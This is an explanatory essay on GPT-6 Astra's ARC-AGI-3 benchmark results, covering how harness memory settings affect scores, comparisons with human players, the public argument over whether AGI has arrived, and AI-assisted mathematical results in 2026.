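OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much here. It describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

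When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, without changing the model itself, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of its previous length.

This may also explain why, oddly, the table shows Astra doing better with no reasoning than with a little when it used the standard harness. A model that does no private reasoning can't lose any, and it may write more of its plans in the notes that the harness keeps.

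### Testing a model and testing a whole system

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%.

The article's title goes too far, though. Astra's lead of 55 points with the standard harness can't come from the adapter. Sol also reached only 38.3% with the same kind of memory, even on the public games, where it had scored higher than on the private ones. Both the better model and the better memory made a large difference.

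Which score to use depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well Astra works with the memory its makers designed for it. It also allows a fairer comparison with people, because the human players could remember their plans between moves. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

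The adapter's memory is much more limited than a person's. It lets Astra use what it worked out earlier in the same game, but the test doesn't show whether Astra would remember the game a week later. In OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, Astra can also keep notes during a long job and search earlier parts of the conversation. This is closer to how an employee uses a notebook, but the notes don't change the model's parameters. Voss's complaint that LLMs don't learn continually therefore still applies to the model, though perhaps not to the model and its notes together.

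### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize also found that Astra, with the adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize found that once the leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

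This weakens one argument for copying human cognition, that people need much less experience than AI to learn something new. In these games, Astra needed less experience than people did, although the score doesn't count its earlier training. Astra was also expensive to run. Its best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 private games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

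### Why a perfect score isn't proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not call the model an AGI. Its reason is that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite goal. A shop owner, by contrast, deals with customers who change their minds, and the work has no definite end point.

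Newer models have since made the benchmark even less useful for finding the leader. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports for the newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
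| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI leads in one column and Anthropic in the other. The games still separate these models from weaker ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

### The argument over whether AGI has arrived

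Brockman ended his briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes this alongside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, the most relevant evidence would be about job performance. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks.

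Huang's statement is even weaker evidence. TechSpot reports that he had already declared AGI once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. His company also sells the chips that such systems run on. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He gave no example, but his standard is close to Chollet's, and critics could meet it by finding one such task. Walsh also objected that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of human intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised the charter's definition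 because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward.

Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester reports that Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had chosen for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

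The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three others are much harder: writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Marcus and Brundage don't appear to have published a current tally. Astra's results are relevant to at least two of the tasks. It learned the games in ARC-AGI-3, although these are much simpler than most commercial video games. It also put a major new proof into a form that a computer could check, but the task requires doing this for any proof in the literature.

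Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped to develop the AGI score but then turned to a list that, in Forrester's view, partly describes superintelligence. But Marcus and Brundage published that list in December 2024, before the AGI score or Astra existed. Forrester is right, though, that the list is too demanding as a test of whether a system matches people. Only seven of the ten tasks are below prize-winning level, and a system needs eight to pass, so almost every human being would fail.

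### The mathematical results of 2026

AI solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, but Astra doesn't deserve the credit for all of them:

| Result | AI system that produced it |
|---|---|
| A smaller bound on the distance between some pairs of primes | GPT-6 Astra |
| An improved bound on unusually large gaps between primes | GPT-6 Astra |
| Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, about networks of points and lines | GPT-5.6 Sol |
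| Proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of primes | Claude, working with Levent Alpöge |

For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. In its other result, Astra improved a term that had not changed for more than 80 years.

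The Navier–Stokes proof came within days of the statements that AGI had arrived. Faisal specifies that it concerns the forced equations, in which an external force acts on the fluid. A more capable OpenAI model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society points out that several systems may be able to do together what none of them can do alone, so the proof doesn't count as Astra's own when judging whether Astra is an AGI.

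These results show how far LLMs have come. Nothing from Soar, HRM, Centaur, LeCun's collaborators, Aigo or Integral AI comes close to them in mathematics. But the results are weaker evidence of broad ability.

### How much of this is scaling

Astra was OpenAI's largest training run, but the company also credits reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). It hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects. The ARC-AGI-3 runs do isolate the effect of the harness, which added 36 points on the highest setting. Astra is therefore poor evidence that a bigger network and more text are enough.

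Astra isn't necessarily evidence for copying human cognition. Reinforcement learning may resemble animal learning, but it is also the kind of general method that Sutton recommended. The memory is a closer case. Soar and ACT-R have had working memory for decades, and Astra's results confirm that a system without enough of it will struggle with a long task. This supports the idea that a general system needs a good memory, but not that the memory has to work like a person's. OpenAI didn't build the adapter from a psychological theory, and it keeps a record that it shortens when it gets too long, whereas in ACT-R each fact becomes harder to recall with time and easier with use.

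Tenenbaum and LeCun both argue that a machine needs to model how the world works. ARC Prize found that Astra built internal models of the games and wrote notes in a compact code of its own. For example, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced.

In another harness, which let it run programs, Astra wrote one to find routes through a maze with guards, added others for combat and moving patrols, and then wrote one that checked its predictions against what happened. Tenenbaum's prototype also writes programs to model a situation, but his team designed it to do that. In the standard harness, the notes had no prescribed format, and Astra developed its shorthand itself.

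A few months earlier, people had to supply more of this structure. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described a harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes an LLM write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. They reported about 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact figures deserve some caution, because they ran the tests themselves on public games and used a stronger model or setting to replay games that had gone badly. Still, the gain over Sol's usual 13.3% is too large to dismiss.

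By September, Astra needed only a general-purpose memory to score 99.9%. The model could apparently now do on its own part of what people had built into the harness, as ARC Prize had predicted. Sutton's Bitter Lesson also predicts this pattern. The result suggests, too, that the structure was useful, whether it came from people or from the model.

Careful design still makes a big difference when computing power is limited. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built around a smaller open LLM. The entry tests guesses about a game with short bursts of moves and saves confirmed and rejected rules in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using one graphics card for nine hours. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices rather than any single one.

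A system designed around cognitive science can be cheaper still. Case and Danger describe one, AlexNot, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It contains no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples, and draws on a theory in which thoughts compete for a shared workspace in the mind. It scores 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, against the 95.0% that OpenAI reports for Astra, but each task costs only $0.000035. Combining it with the previous year's winning neural network raised the score to 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, and Case and Danger say the pair does better than either alone.

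Researchers could test the value of human-like memory more directly by comparing OpenAI's compaction with a memory that follows ACT-R's equation, using the same LLM and the same set of new games. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a better choice than Astra, which already scores 99.9% and has almost no room to improve.
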